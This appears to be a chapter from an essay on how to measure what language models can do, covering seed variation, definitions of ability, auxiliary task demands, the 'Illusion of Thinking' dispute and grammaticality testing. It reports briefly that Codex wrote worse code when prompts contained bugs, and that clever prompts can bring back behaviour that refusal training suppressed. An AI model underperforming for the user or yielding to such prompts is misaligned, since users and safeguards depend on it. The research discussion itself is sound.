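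If "the function" means what the weights would produce with exact arithmetic, no computer has ever run it. Liebesman imagines a comparable case, in which a composer specifies that a song lasts three minutes, but it is performed only twice, by incompetent musicians who get the length wrong both times. It is still a three-minute song. Similarly, the exact function can rank "know" above "have" even if some actual runs of the model do the opposite.

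For most capability claims the difference hardly matters, because the correct answer scores far above or far below the alternatives on every machine. But when a result depends on a near tie, "the model solves this problem" is true of some runs and false of others. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many answers and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. An average over several runs is also better evidence about the function than a single score, which may partly reflect the machine.

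### One recipe, many networks

The trained network is one of many that the same training recipe could have produced. A recipe specifies the architecture, the data and the training procedure, while a number called the random seed determines the details left to chance, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The recipe is a type, and the networks it produces from different seeds are its tokens. This stretches Peirce's definition, since a trained network is a function and not an object in a particular place, but Liebesman notes that we can think of the number 2 as a token of the type "prime number". A network can therefore be both a token of its recipe and a type whose tokens are its runs.

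In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen showed how different such networks can be. They further trained many copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and the seeds changed only the initial values of a small added layer and the order of the examples.

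The copies had almost the same scores on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to detect whether a copy assumed that one sentence follows from another whenever they contain the same words. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" does not imply that the pilot thanked the nurse. Some copies were nearly always wrong on items of this kind, while others were right more often than not. Conclusions about how "BERT" handles such sentences would therefore have depended on the random seed if only one copy had been trained.

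Later work suggests that training is more stable than this result might imply. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues repeated the whole of pretraining with new seeds for small Pythia models of several sizes. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, apart from a few outlying runs. The two findings are compatible, because the copies of BERT also agreed on the standard test and differed only on unusual sentences, where several ways of solving the training examples led to different answers. Similar average scores therefore do not show that two networks have learned the same thing. It is hard to find out how much the largest models vary in this way, because training one several times to compare seeds would be extremely expensive.

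Whether the random seed matters depends on the claim. A claim about a released model normally concerns one set of weights, so it does not matter that another seed would have produced a different network. The claim "This way of training produces models that understand who thanked whom" is about the training method. One successful network shows that the method can produce such a model, but researchers have to train several networks to learn how often it does.

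### Is competence a type?

Linguists use the type–token distinction alongside similar pairs, such as Chomsky's competence and performance and the older *langue* and *parole* (a shared language and the individual acts of speaking it). Hutton's *Abstraction and Instance* (1990) discusses how linguistics relies on these pairs. Wetzel calls the book cautionary and describes the reliance as universal and largely unexamined. Because each pair contrasts something general with something particular, it is easy to conflate them and conclude that competence is to performance as type is to token.

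If this were true, every piece of performance would be an instance of competence, because every token is an instance of its type. Slips of the tongue are a counterexample. If a tired speaker says "The keys to the cabinet is missing", she produces a token of that string, but not an instance of her knowledge of English agreement. Likewise, when the example model answers "Sydney", it produces a token of the string "Sydney", which is just as much a type as "Canberra". Every output is a token of some string type, whether it is right or wrong, whereas the purpose of the notion of competence is to separate errors from what a system can do.

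A defender of the equation could reply that tokens can be defective too. "Tablle" is a token of "table" despite the extra letter. Wetzel also describes Wolterstorff's theory that species and works of art are kinds that can have badly formed examples as well as properly formed ones. A slip might then be a badly formed token of the speaker's competence.

The trouble with this reply is that a defective token need not come from a competent source. Liebesman suggests that a botched performance of "Hey Jude" may count as a performance of the song because of the performer's intentions or a historical connection with the song. Someone who cannot sing could therefore give one. If a wrong sum is a badly formed token of anything, it is a badly formed token of addition, and a program that guesses at random produces those too. Classifying an error this way identifies the task the system was attempting,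 but does not show whether the system is competent at it.

The equation also requires competence to be the sort of thing that a type is. The word "the" does not belong to any one speaker, and it survives when a speaker dies. Competence, in the sense that matters for testing, belongs to a system. A person can lose it through a brain injury, and a model can lose it if its developers train it further on something else. We can of course speak of the ability to add in general, which a child and a calculator share. But then the general ability is the type, and the child's own ability is one of its tokens. Performance comes in types and tokens as well, so the two distinctions cut across each other:

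| | Type | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ability to add | This network's ability to add |
| Performance | Answering "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" | The "57" that this network output at noon today |

The comparison between competence and types still partly holds. A competence may never show in any actual performance, just as a three-minute song may never get a three-minute performance. People also learn about both types and competence largely from particular cases. But one clearly printed "the" is usually enough to learn how the word is spelled, while one correct sum is weak evidence that a model can add, because the model may have guessed.

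A language model's distribution assigns probabilities to string types, and sampling produces tokens of those types. Competence is a property of the system, distinct from both the distribution and the tokens. If a system has this competence, that helps explain why the distribution favours correct answers over a wide range of prompts.

### From a sample to an ideal rule

Three separate gaps lie between sampled outputs and a conclusion about competence. The most familiar is between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. If the probability of "Canberra" is 0.3, it may easily appear once in one set of ten answers and five times in the next, although the model has not changed. Collecting more samples narrows this gap. With 10,000 answers, the observed share will usually be within one percentage point of the true figure.

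A model's distribution can also differ from one prompt to another. The example model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 after "The capital of Australia is", but it might give it 0.9 after "The Australian parliament meets in the city of". A million samples from the first prompt would not reveal this. The tester has to try other prompts and, because the possible wordings are endless, decide which are a reasonable test of the ability. The same applies to the other background conditions.

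A gap remains between any distribution and an ideal rule. The rule for addition allows only 57 as the answer to 23 + 34, and it also covers numbers too long to fit into any model's context. A model that uses softmax always gives 58 some probability, so its distribution never exactly matches the rule. Even a tester who knew every probability under every prompt would need a reason to treat the errors as slips, such as evidence about the mechanism that caused them. More sampling from the same distributions would not provide that reason.

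## What it means to say that a model can do something

A person who can swim still has that ability while asleep, and a model may be able to add even when nobody is running it. Claims about what a model can do therefore go beyond any record of its outputs. Harding and Sharadin asked what must be true of a model for such a claim to hold. They drew on an old philosophical debate about human abilities and moved towards a definition by working out why simpler ones fail.

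Their human example is a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. The question is whether he has this general ability, not what he will say about the next vase. To test him, somebody has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer, and a poor choice can invalidate the test. If all the vases are from the Yuan dynasty, for instance, we learn little from his answers about his ability with Ming vases unless the two kinds are similar. Even with well-chosen questions, it is not obvious how to infer an ability from his answers.

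### One success

The simplest definition is that a model can do a task if it has done it at least once. Harding and Sharadin refute this with an imaginary machine called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token from its vocabulary with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it could in principle give the same answer as an excellent language model. Under the one-success definition, a single lucky run would prove that UNIFORM can translate contracts, but Harding and Sharadin think such a machine can do very few things.

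Harding and Sharadin argue that "can" has more than one meaning. A coin can land heads ten times in a row, in the sense that nothing rules it out, but nobody credits the coin with a skill. UNIFORM can translate a contract only in this sense, so the fact that it produced the translation doesn't show that it has the ability to translate. For the same reason, an impressive output picked out of many is weak evidence of what a model is able to do.

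### Reliable success under fixed conditions

A better definition requires the model to succeed reliably on a range of suitable questions. UNIFORM fails this requirement, but Kevin may also fail it if the light is poor or something distracts him, even though he still has the ability. If the definition fixes one set of background conditions, a language model can gain or lose abilities when the prompt changes, because worked examples, a different sampling method or a different way of splitting the text can raise its score while its weights stay the same.

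Test conditions can cause a model to fail through auxiliary factors, which are influences on performance that are not part of the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf, who use this term, distinguish three kinds in language models.

Task demands are what a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. One dispute about them concerns puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves two places forward, so the answer is MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.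 People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page, so the same demand can be much harder for one participant than for another.

Limits on computation at test time are a separate reason a model can fail, whatever the task demands. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before producing output. One test sentence was about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars, and the model had to fill in what "were too big". After a few repetitions, it gave the higher probability to "jars", which makes no sense, but after more repetitions it favoured "glow sticks". The weights and the question were the same, and the model did not have to write out any reasoning.

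Interference between mechanisms occurs when a network has learned a good method but another process inside it corrupts the result. Similarly, a bilingual child may do worse on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere. In the modular-addition networks mentioned earlier, memorised answers interfered with the learned method. Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks of this kind can contain several methods at once, so a cruder method might still distort the results of a better one.

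In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much difference such obstacles make for 12 leading models that accept images and video as well as text. They broke ten complex tasks into 46 smaller ones. For example, to put several views of a scene in order, a model may first have to work out where the camera stood. Each model attempted the tasks unaided and then with the correct answers to the preliminary steps in its prompt. This help raised average accuracy on reasoning tasks from 41% to 72%, which removed more than half of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, almost three quarters of the errors remained, so the difficulty there seems to lie mostly in the final step.

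The 72% figure may still overstate the models' ability. When Hu and colleagues supplied wrong answers to the preliminary steps, 10 of the 12 models did better on the reasoning tasks than they had unaided. Seeing the problem laid out in steps apparently helps even if the steps contain mistakes, so some of the improvement may come from a hint about method rather than from removing an obstacle.

### The dispute over nested sentences

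The earlier comparison of people and models on nested sentences shows how the choice of conditions can reverse a conclusion. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) used sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red." The inner verb, "holds", must agree with "man", and the outer verb, "are", with "keys". At each verb, they checked whether the model gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 transformer language model, and an LSTM, an older type of network.

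The largest GPT-2 made almost no mistakes on these sentences, and the smaller ones got at most 20% wrong in any condition. Lakretz and colleagues then added three words to the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red." With this pattern of plural, singular and plural nouns, every model chose the wrong inner verb more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Distance alone could not explain this, because the models still did better than chance on the outer verb, which is even further from its noun. People also find the inner verb harder, but in an earlier experiment with Italian sentences they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers have a weakness in processing nested structure.

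Lampinen overturned this comparison by giving Chinchilla, a much larger model than GPT-2, examples to match the training the people had received. According to Millière, Lampinen also went back to the human data and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, even after their training.

Lampinen had changed both the model and the prompt, so the larger model might explain the improvement. But GPT-3, also far larger than GPT-2, had failed to beat chance in the same condition without examples, which suggests that the examples mattered more than the size. The original result was correct as a report of what GPT-2 did without preparation, but it did not support a general conclusion about transformers or a comparison with people who had been prepared.

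### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A later dispute was about how much a model has to write. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They suspected that ordinary mathematics benchmarks had leaked into the training data, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

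Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They ran each puzzle 25 times at each size, with a limit of about 64,000 tokens per answer. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. Near the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less working as the puzzles got harder, although they were far from the length limit. The researchers inferred that the reasoning models had not developed a general ability to solve problems that require planning.

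*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the experiment could not distinguish "reasoning from typing". (According to its acknowledgments, the chatbot Claude Opus wrote most of it.) The scoring required a complete list of moves, which for the Tower of Hanoi soon becomes enormous as disks are added. The table shows how much room the limit leaves for each move. Its last column assumes a solver that knows the method perfectly but makes a random error once every thousand moves on average.

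| Disks | Minimum moves | Text tokens available per move | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about 2,060 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | about 250 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 63 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 16 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 2 | practically zero |

With 15 disks, the answer hardly fits within the limit, whatever the model understands. With 12, it may fit, but even rare mistakes will make nearly every attempt fail. We should therefore expect a sudden fall in accuracy from a solver that has the method and makes occasional mistakes.

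The critics also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river puzzle, each person needs protection from the other people's agents, and the boat held three people for all the larger groups. Mathematicians have long known that five pairs can cross under these rules but six cannot, so failure on the impossible puzzles is not evidence that a model lacks an ability.

But neither objection explains the whole result. Swapping ten checkers of each colour takes only 120 moves, well within the limit, and accuracy collapsed on that puzzle too as it grew. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the models did no better when the prompt contained an explicit procedure for solving the puzzle. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the procedure, not discovering it. Carrying it out involves more than "typing", since a solver has to keep track of where every disk is to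 choose a legal move.

The two sides were therefore partly talking about different abilities. The experiment is good evidence that these models, all from early 2025 or before, could not carry out a long exact procedure by writing down every step, but poor evidence that they did not understand the procedure. To test understanding, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends accepting solutions in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves. That would remove the problem of length, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model might produce a correct program from memory.

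### Success under some conditions

A model can fail at a task just because conditions are bad, so a natural view is that it can do the task if it does it reliably under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and think most people who work with language models have it in mind. On this analysis, Kevin counts as able if he does well in good light, and Chinchilla counts as able if it does well after a few examples.

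This definition is too broad because it places no condition on how the model succeeds. Suppose a tester enters "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. The answer is correct, but the model did not need to add to produce it. Requiring reliability does not exclude such cases, because a prompting strategy can be any procedure that turns questions into inputs. The tester could work out every sum beforehand and put the answer in each prompt, and the model would be right every time. Under this definition, any model that can copy a number can add, and any model that can copy a page can prove whatever theorem the tester has already proved.

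Real coincidences are harder to spot. Kevin might have memorised the vases, or he might be sorting them by how worn they look, which works as long as the forgeries are in worse condition. Harding and Sharadin find both problems in language models. The word-matching shortcut that some copies of BERT used, described earlier, is one of three simple rules that McCoy and colleagues (2019) had already identified. These rules largely explained BERT's high scores on standard inference tests, and BERT did much worse on examples where the rules led to the wrong answer.

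Kıcıman and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a well-known collection of questions about which of two things causes the other, and found that the model had memorised most of the collection. Its correct answers therefore could not show whether it was able to work out causes.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) raises a similar doubt about concepts. Models that could correctly explain a concept, such as a rhyme scheme, often failed to use it, for instance when completing a poem in that scheme. Examiners can ask students for a definition because people who can give one can usually apply the idea too. If that link is weaker in language models, the same question measures something different in them. Some of these failures may be due to auxiliary demands, since rhyme depends on sounds that spelling does not always show. Even so, a correct definition does not establish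 that a model can use the concept.

A shortcut does not always rule out an ability. If Kevin's rule about wear gave the right answer for every possible vase, Harding and Sharadin would say that he can detect forgeries by using it. They would also allow that an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has memorised can safely employ him. Kevin can detect forgeries at that auction house, although he lacks the general ability.

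### Success when the output is directed at the task

Harding and Sharadin add a condition to exclude coincidences. On their definition, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They say the model is "trying" when it produces such an output, but this is only shorthand, and the definition does not require the model to have intentions.

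They also propose a behavioural test. An output counts as directed at the task if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester alters something that does not. The test separates a model that adds from models that produce 57 for other reasons:

| Change to the input | Model that adds | Model told to output 57 | Model told to output a random number from 50 to 60 |
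|---|---|---|---|
| 23 becomes 24 | 58 | 57 | probably a new number |
| "+" becomes "plus" | 57 | 57 | probably a new number |

The model told to output 57 fails the test because its answer does not change with the sum. The random model fails because its answer changes when only the wording does. A model can pass the test and still add badly. For example, its output would be directed at addition if it answered 56 to the original question in either wording and 57 after the change to 24, even though both answers would be wrong.

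The full protocol for testing a model has five steps:

1. Decide how to test the ability and prepare many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions and put all the questions to the model under each set.
3. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen and registered in advance.
4. Discard the outputs that are not.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain. Otherwise conclude that it does not.

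The negative conclusion in the last step is stronger than the definition supports, because the definition covers all possible background conditions and a tester can try only a few.

Discarding outputs causes a more serious difficulty. Suppose a model gets 60 sums out of 100 right. If the 40 wrong answers are near misses that vary with the numbers being added, they count as attempts, and the model scores 60%. If they are nonsense unrelated to those numbers, the tester discards them, and the model scores 100%. The model therefore gets a higher score for failing in a worse way. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this. They warn that the evidence weakens as the tester discards more outputs, and that testers should hesitate to claim a model has an ability if it attempts only a narrow range of questions. They also suggest reporting how often a model attempts a task where this matters in practice.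 In the example, "60 attempts in 100, all correct" is much more informative than "100%".

In the extreme case, the model never attempts the task, so it is trivially true that all its attempts succeed, just as it is true that all the unicorns in an empty field are white. Read this way, the definition would give UNIFORM every ability. Harding and Sharadin discuss a more realistic case, in which developers have trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. We would want to say that the model can no longer produce hate speech, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

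They offer an amendment in case the definition needs one. The amended definition would also require that some action be practically available to the model and that this action would normally lead to success if the model tried it. For a language model, they measure availability by the total probability of the strings that count as performing the action. UNIFORM would fail this requirement because it gives almost no probability to any useful string. The drawback is that an ability would then depend partly on the model's distribution, and availability comes in degrees.

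Harding and Sharadin admit further limits to the behavioural test. It cannot distinguish two abilities that always lead to the same outputs, which may be true of understanding a text and tracking which words tend to occur together. It also needs changes that do not matter to the task, and these are hard to find in translation because almost any change to the source text calls for a different result. Finally, the same behaviour may have several explanations, and we know much less about how language models work than we assume about people when we explain their behaviour. For these reasons they think some cases will require evidence from inside the model.

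Despite these problems, separating attempts from successes clears up some familiar confusions. Worked examples in a prompt can show a model which task to attempt, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes its attempts more successful. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces the attempts, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can bring back behaviour that the training seemed to have removed. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would still have the ability, but the system of model and filter would not.

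### Latent and absent abilities

The idea that a model can have an ability it does not show predates this analysis. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, says that a model is capable of a task if it has the "possibly latent" capacity to perform it. The appendix gives two sufficient conditions. The first is that people can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, training it further on far less data than it originally learned from, or altering its internals, provided the technique uses abilities the model already has. The second is that the model is capable of another task that we know requires this one.

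The appendix used this definition to interpret bugs in Codex's code. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it contained good code, and the gap was wider in larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Since the good prompts showed that Codex could do better, the appendix treated the buggy code as a sign that the model was continuing the pattern in the prompt instead of doing what the user wanted. It acknowledged that the prompts might have made the model perform worse simply because they were unusual.

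Both conditions are hard to apply. A tester has to know whether a technique revealed an ability or added one, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Someone who sees only a model's outputs can rarely be sure that one task requires another. For example, multiplying 12 by 13 seems to require addition, but a model might have memorised the product.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) draw the line elsewhere. For them, a capability is a measurable behaviour, and it is present if the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a network's activations while it runs. The two definitions agree about ordinary cases but disagree about brief training:

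| What it takes for the model to succeed | *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* | Balasubramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Capable | Present |
| A special prompt or steering | Capable | Latent |
| A little further training | Capable, if this reveals an existing ability | Absent |
| Extensive further training | Not shown to be capable | Absent |

Steering can have large effects. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the average difference between a 14-billion-weight model's activations with and without a prompt to reason step by step, then converted that difference to fit a model half the size. Adding it to the smaller model's activations raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 8.0% to 20.1%, slightly above the 18.2% achieved by a version with further training and a step-by-step prompt.

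The tester added the same numbers for every problem, so they could not contain the individual answers. At most, they could push the smaller model towards a general way of working that it was already able to follow. So although the numbers came from another model, they did not bring the ability in from outside, unlike the prompt that contained the sum. The result is decent evidence of a latent ability, but the ability is modest, since the steered model still got about four in five problems wrong.

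### Who decides which conditions are fair

All these definitions require someone to choose the conditions. Harding and Sharadin let the choice depend on the purpose of the test. To find out what a commercial chatbot will do for its users, a tester should vary only what users can change, which is often just the prompt. To find out what the weights make possible, the tester may vary everything else.

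To compare many language models in their HELM project, Liang and colleagues gave them all the same prompts and deliberately avoided wording tailored to one model. Harding and Sharadin object that the same prompt may handicap one model more than another, just as the same dim light may trouble Kevin more than a colleague with better eyes. They would look for the conditions that suit each model best and use the behavioural test to exclude prompts that give the answer away. Their method is fairer to the models, but it favours whoever has the most time to search for good prompts. Using identical prompts takes less work and is closer to what happens when a user asks several chatbots the same question.

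The choice also depends on how the tester defines the ability. Hu and colleagues had to decide which steps were preliminary before they could say how well a model did on the final one. In the Apple dispute, the length limit is an unfair obstacle if the ability is understanding the puzzle, but a fair condition if the ability is writing out a correct solution within that limit. Facts about the model's weights don't determine which of these abilities the tester should care about. Once the tester has named the ability, though, much of the disagreement can be tested by experiment, as it was when Lampinen added the missing examples.

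The people who run a test usually choose its conditions, and critics object after the results are out. Commercial developers have a further advantage because they control instructions and filters that outsiders cannot inspect. Harding and Sharadin ask testers to register in advance how they will recognise an attempt. Testers could also register the prompts, the length limit and the failures they will excuse, before they know which choices would favour the model.

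## Measuring linguistic knowledge by probability or by prompt

Researchers can test whether a language model has learned English grammar by looking at the probabilities it gives to sentences or by asking it which sentences are correct. They have used both methods on the same models, and often on the same sentences, so grammar offers the most direct comparison between a model's distribution and its answers. The two methods often give different results, and linguists have drawn opposite conclusions about the same models depending on which method they trusted.

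### Two tests of one rule

A minimal pair is an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in one feature. For example, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" form a minimal pair, because "every child" takes a singular verb in English.

The direct method compares the string probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Both start with "Every child", so the factors for these words cancel out. Suppose that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" 0.0005, and that it gives "studied" 0.001 after "has" and 0.002 after "have". The products are 0.00002 and 0.000001, so the grammatical sentence is 20 times as probable. The tester counts this as a success, although both sentences are very improbable and "studied" is more probable after "have" than after "has".

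The other method is to number the two sentences, ask the model which is the better English sentence, and check whether it answers 1 or 2. Researchers call this a metalinguistic prompt because it is a question about language. A model that has learned the agreement rule can still fail if it has not learned what "better English sentence" means or how to match its answer to the numbering. These are auxiliary demands, as described in the previous section.

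Hu and Levy compared the methods in 2023 on six models, three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They ran four experiments:

1. Predicting the last word of a text, using 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items too recent to be in the training data.
2. Choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
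3. Judging the sentences of minimal pairs one at a time.
4. Comparing the two sentences of each pair.

In each experiment they took the direct measurement and tried three prompts: a short question, an instruction, and a longer question that put more text between the sentence and the answer. Even with the prompts they read probabilities, such as those of "Yes" and "No" or of "1" and "2", instead of sampling answers, so random sampling cannot explain any difference between the methods. The weights were also the same, and only the text given to the model changed.

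The direct method nearly always gave the best results, with a few exceptions. The smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best after an instruction, and two of the OpenAI models did relatively well with one of the prompts on sentences like the one about the archer. Prompts containing both sentences of a pair worked better than prompts containing one, at least for models that did better than chance. Answers to the prompts matched the direct measurements less closely as the task became less like predicting the next word.

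A small trial in Chinese gave the opposite result. One OpenAI model ranked 60% of the minimal pairs correctly by string probability, but 80% when a prompt asked it to compare them. Hu and Levy suggest that this model, which was optimised for English, may need some Chinese text before the sentence to give it sensible probabilities. They also note that they tried only three prompt wordings and included no worked examples, and that more of either might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

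From these results, Hu and Levy proposed that a language model's competence lies in its distribution over strings and its performance in its responses to prompts. They were answering the linguist Roni Katzir, who had argued that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to these models. A person who makes a slip can correct it with more time, but a model's weights and context fix its next-word probabilities, so Katzir concluded that a model's failure must be a failure of competence. Hu and Levy replied that a model's probabilities may reflect a rule after one text but not after another. They added that models correct some errors when they can write out their reasoning first, which weakens the claim that more time does not help them.

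### Why small models lose more

If prompts add demands of their own, weaker models should have more trouble meeting them. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this idea from research on children of different ages. They compared models of different sizes and the same models at different stages of training. If a weak model lacked an ability, it would do equally badly however one tested it.

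They found instead that the gap between scores on demanding and less demanding tests was largest in the smallest and least trained models. This held for grammar and word prediction, where they compared prompts with direct measurements of probability, and for two kinds of reasoning, where they compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list.

One of their puzzles shows why writing an answer can be harder than choosing one. A chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer. In the version with a choice, the model passes if it gives "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3". In the version where it has to write the answer, it may fail because some third continuation is more probable than either.

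Prompting can exaggerate differences in grammatical ability between models. Suppose a small model ranks 80% of minimal pairs correctly and a large one 90%. When prompted, the small model fails to interpret the question half the time and answers at random, while the large one does so a tenth of the time. The small model will then score 65% and the large one 86%. The difference has grown from 10 points to 21, so a chart of the prompted scores would greatly overstate how much grammar improves with model size.

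Hu and Frank used a single wording for each metalinguistic task, so the size of the gap they found may depend on the wording. They also mention contrary work by West and colleagues, who found that models were better at producing answers than at choosing them. The wrong options in that study were deliberately tempting, so choosing from a list is not always the easier test.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

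The best-known dispute over the two methods took place in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested ChatGPT and two earlier OpenAI models (davinci2 and davinci3 for short). They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight constructions. One ungrammatical sentence, about an athlete and a stolen trophy, has the same nested structure as the earlier sentence about the key but lacks the verb for what the athlete did with the trophy.

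They asked each model ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct in English. Only 57% of the 2,400 answers were right, and 75% were "yes". Davinci3 answered "yes" 89% of the time, so it was right about nearly all the grammatical sentences and wrong about most of the others. On average, almost two of a model's ten answers to a sentence differed from its more frequent answer. Native English speakers who judged the same sentences were much better at spotting the ungrammatical ones, and their answers, unlike the models', became more consistent with repetition.

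The models ran on their default settings, so some of the inconsistency may be due to random sampling. Dentella and colleagues reply that randomness should affect only how a model phrases an answer, since "yes" and "no" can't both be true. When they replaced each set of ten answers with the more frequent one, which removes most of the sampling noise, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85% and the models did even worse on ungrammatical sentences. Sampling had partly hidden the bias toward "yes", so it cannot have caused the low accuracy.

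Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, gave each of the 80 sentences a partner that differed only in the relevant feature, and compared string probabilities. The models ranked all or nearly all the pairs correctly in every construction except deeply nested sentences like the one about the trophy, on which people also scored only 47%. The probabilities even predicted how people had answered. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people had accepted it, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. (Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, so a less probable string has a higher surprisal.)

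They also objected to the way the original study scored people and models. Some participants accepted every sentence in which "themselves" referred to one person, and 43% accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", although the study counted both kinds as ungrammatical. These participants may speak a slightly different variety of English.

Finally, people had pressed one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction as the people, to respond with C for correct or N for not correct, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all of them except davinci2. With this fairer prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people, even by the original study's scoring. Davinci2 and davinci3 still did little better than chance, although davinci3 no longer had the bias and its string probabilities had been right about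 most constructions.

*Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), written by the original study's team, objects that the new test replaced judgements of single sentences with comparisons between two. People can tell that a sentence breaks a rule without seeing a corrected version. The reply argues that if probability reflects grammaticality, there should be a surprisal threshold above which sentences are ungrammatical. Leivada and colleagues looked for the best threshold in the new data and found that it classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as the models' original answers. They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as correct, although the model should have given a single letter.

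The two sides were measuring different capabilities. Dentella and colleagues require a system that knows a rule of grammar to say correctly whether a single sentence obeys it, and to give the same answer every time. For Hu and colleagues, it is enough that the model assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a matched pair. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, considers such notions of knowledge incommensurable. A model can rank every pair correctly without classifying the ungrammatical sentence as wrong, because that sentence only has to be less likely than the other.

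The dispute is still about more than words, because each result is evidence of something about the models. The original experiment shows that three models from 2022 and 2023 could not reliably classify sentences when asked, which matters to anyone who wants to use them to correct an essay or who claims they judge language as people do. It is weak evidence that they had failed to learn the rules, and Millière thinks the later results strongly qualify it. The threshold test also has a weakness, because each additional word normally adds surprisal, so a long grammatical sentence can easily fall on the wrong side of any fixed threshold.

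### Messages and errors

Three of the researchers who wrote the 2024 answer later worked out when a comparison of probabilities says something about grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start with how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and usually expresses it according to the rules, but sometimes makes an error. The probability of a string is therefore a sum over every message that could have led to it, with or without an error:

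P(string) = sum over messages of P(message) × [P(no error | message) × P(string | message, no error) + P(error | message) × P(string | message, error)]

To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. They also assume that errors are rare and that an erroneous string usually resembles the intended one. If ε is the chance of an error and K the number of different errors possible at each step, the sum reduces to two approximations:

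P(grammatical string) ≈ P(its message)

P(ungrammatical string) ≈ (ε ÷ K) × P(messages whose correct wording is one error away)

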